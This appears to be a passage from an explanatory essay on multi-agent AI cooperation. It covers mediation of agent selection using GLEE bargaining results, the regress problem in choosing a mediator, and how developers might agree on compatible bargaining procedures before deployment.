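Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that mediation should begin earlier, when owners choose which agents to deploy. Each owner picks a model, a prompt and a set of tools, and how well that choice works depends on what the other owners pick, so the choice is itself a game whose equilibrium can be bad for everyone. If two owners agree on a message format before deployment, their agents won't conflict over it. A check at this stage could also have revealed that three users wanted the same backend, each in a different language.

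They test the idea on data from GLEE, a benchmark of bargaining between language models. Two owners, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models to haggle for them, and Alice's agent makes the first offer. The payoffs are the average results for each pair of models across dozens of market conditions. Without mediation, the only Nash equilibrium is for Alice to choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob to choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Alice gets about 0.047 and Bob 0.026, a total of 0.073.

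A platform could restrict both owners to Google's Gemini models, excluding the outdated Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the new equilibrium, the total is 11.26% higher. But if Gemini 1.5 Flash is also allowed, there is a second equilibrium that is worse than having no restriction, so a platform could easily do harm by making a small mistake in which models it allows. A platform that sells Gemini models would also have a commercial reason to impose such a rule.

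Alternatively, the platform could draw a pair of models from a fixed plan, recommend one to each owner, and give vouchers, such as computing credits, if both follow the recommendation. This raises the total by about 29.6%, to 0.0952. The vouchers cost about 10% of the original total, so the gain is roughly 20% if the platform counts them as a loss.

These are calculations from the behaviour of old models, and no real owners made the choices. They also treat the average payoffs as exact. They show that the choice of agents can matter, but they are a poor estimate of how much a platform would gain today.

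Madmon and Tennenholtz discuss the objection that markets may correct themselves as owners learn and adapt, while a mediator's rules could discourage experiments or push everyone towards the same design. They accept that some interactions are better left alone, and call for ways to identify those that need a mediator, such as cases where one side has far more information or computing power.

The other objection is that a higher total can still leave somebody worse off, including outsiders such as a company whose tool the mediator discourages. Madmon and Tennenholtz reply that designers can require every party to gain, or penalise large individual losses. Strictly requiring every party to gain would rule out their own example of banning the market-price tool, because the ban left company 2 slightly worse off.

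### Who chooses the mediator?

Agents that can't agree on an outcome may not agree on a mediator either. In the game from Stastny and colleagues, agent 1 will want a mediator that maximises the total payoff, and agent 2 will want one that protects the worse-off agent, because each wants the rule that leads to its preferred outcome. A vote, such as the approval voting in *CoopEval*, could end in the same kind of split.

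Whatever method the agents use to choose a fairness rule will favour one of them, so they first have to agree on the method. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily help, because there may be several reasonable rules and no neutral way to pick one. Making each agent loyal to its owner doesn't necessarily help either, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also points out, because the owners may want different things.

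The regress is less serious when the available mediators are similar. In the game between Rust and Go, the choice of language is worth 2 points to each agent. Suppose one mediator picks Rust 55% of the time and another picks it 45% of the time. Each agent averages 2.1 points with the mediator it prefers and 1.9 with the other, so the choice of mediator is worth only 0.2 points. Farrell's work on cheap talk suggests that the agents would lose less by arguing over this smaller difference.

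Torges argues that developers should settle on compatible procedures before deployment, partly because they know less at that stage about who will benefit. Suppose one procedure would give the first agent 3 and the second 1, another would reverse those payoffs, and failing to agree would give both agents 0. If a developer has no idea which side its agent will be on, both procedures have an expected value of 2, so it has no reason to hold out for either. Even if it is 60% sure which procedure favours its agent, the expected values differ only slightly, at 2.2 and 1.8. Torges adds that people tend to care more about avoiding a disaster than about winning the largest possible share.

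Developers could agree on a measure of joint welfare for their agents to maximise, or on how to combine two agents' conflicting accounts of a dispute. They could also give the same guidelines to the people who rate agents' behaviour in bargaining exercises. Joint tournaments between their agents before release might reveal incompatible behaviour. Requiring each new system to work with existing ones would help too, but it would reward whoever released first, which might encourage developers to rush.

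Torges doesn't assume that developers will succeed, since they face a bargaining problem of their own. If one developer is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to its choice. In a close race, each may commit to a different procedure before seeing what the others have chosen. Competition law may also limit what they can agree on.

There are good reasons to leave some of the choice to the agents. They know the dispute, and a procedure chosen without that knowledge may miss a deal that both sides would prefer. Developers may also choose procedures that suit themselves rather than the people who use their agents. Torges himself says advanced agents might be reasonable enough to work out an acceptable rule together, though he sees no guarantee that training will produce such agents. The truces in Anthropic's migration experiment are encouraging, but only as evidence about copies of one model.

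As a compromise, developers or platforms could set only a fallback and let the agents replace it with any mediator they both prefer. For Rust and Go, the fallback could be a coin toss, so that the agents would no longer clash if they failed to agree on a mediator. But an agent that can already lock the other out has no reason to accept the toss, so the gateway that enforces it has to be in place before the dispute begins.
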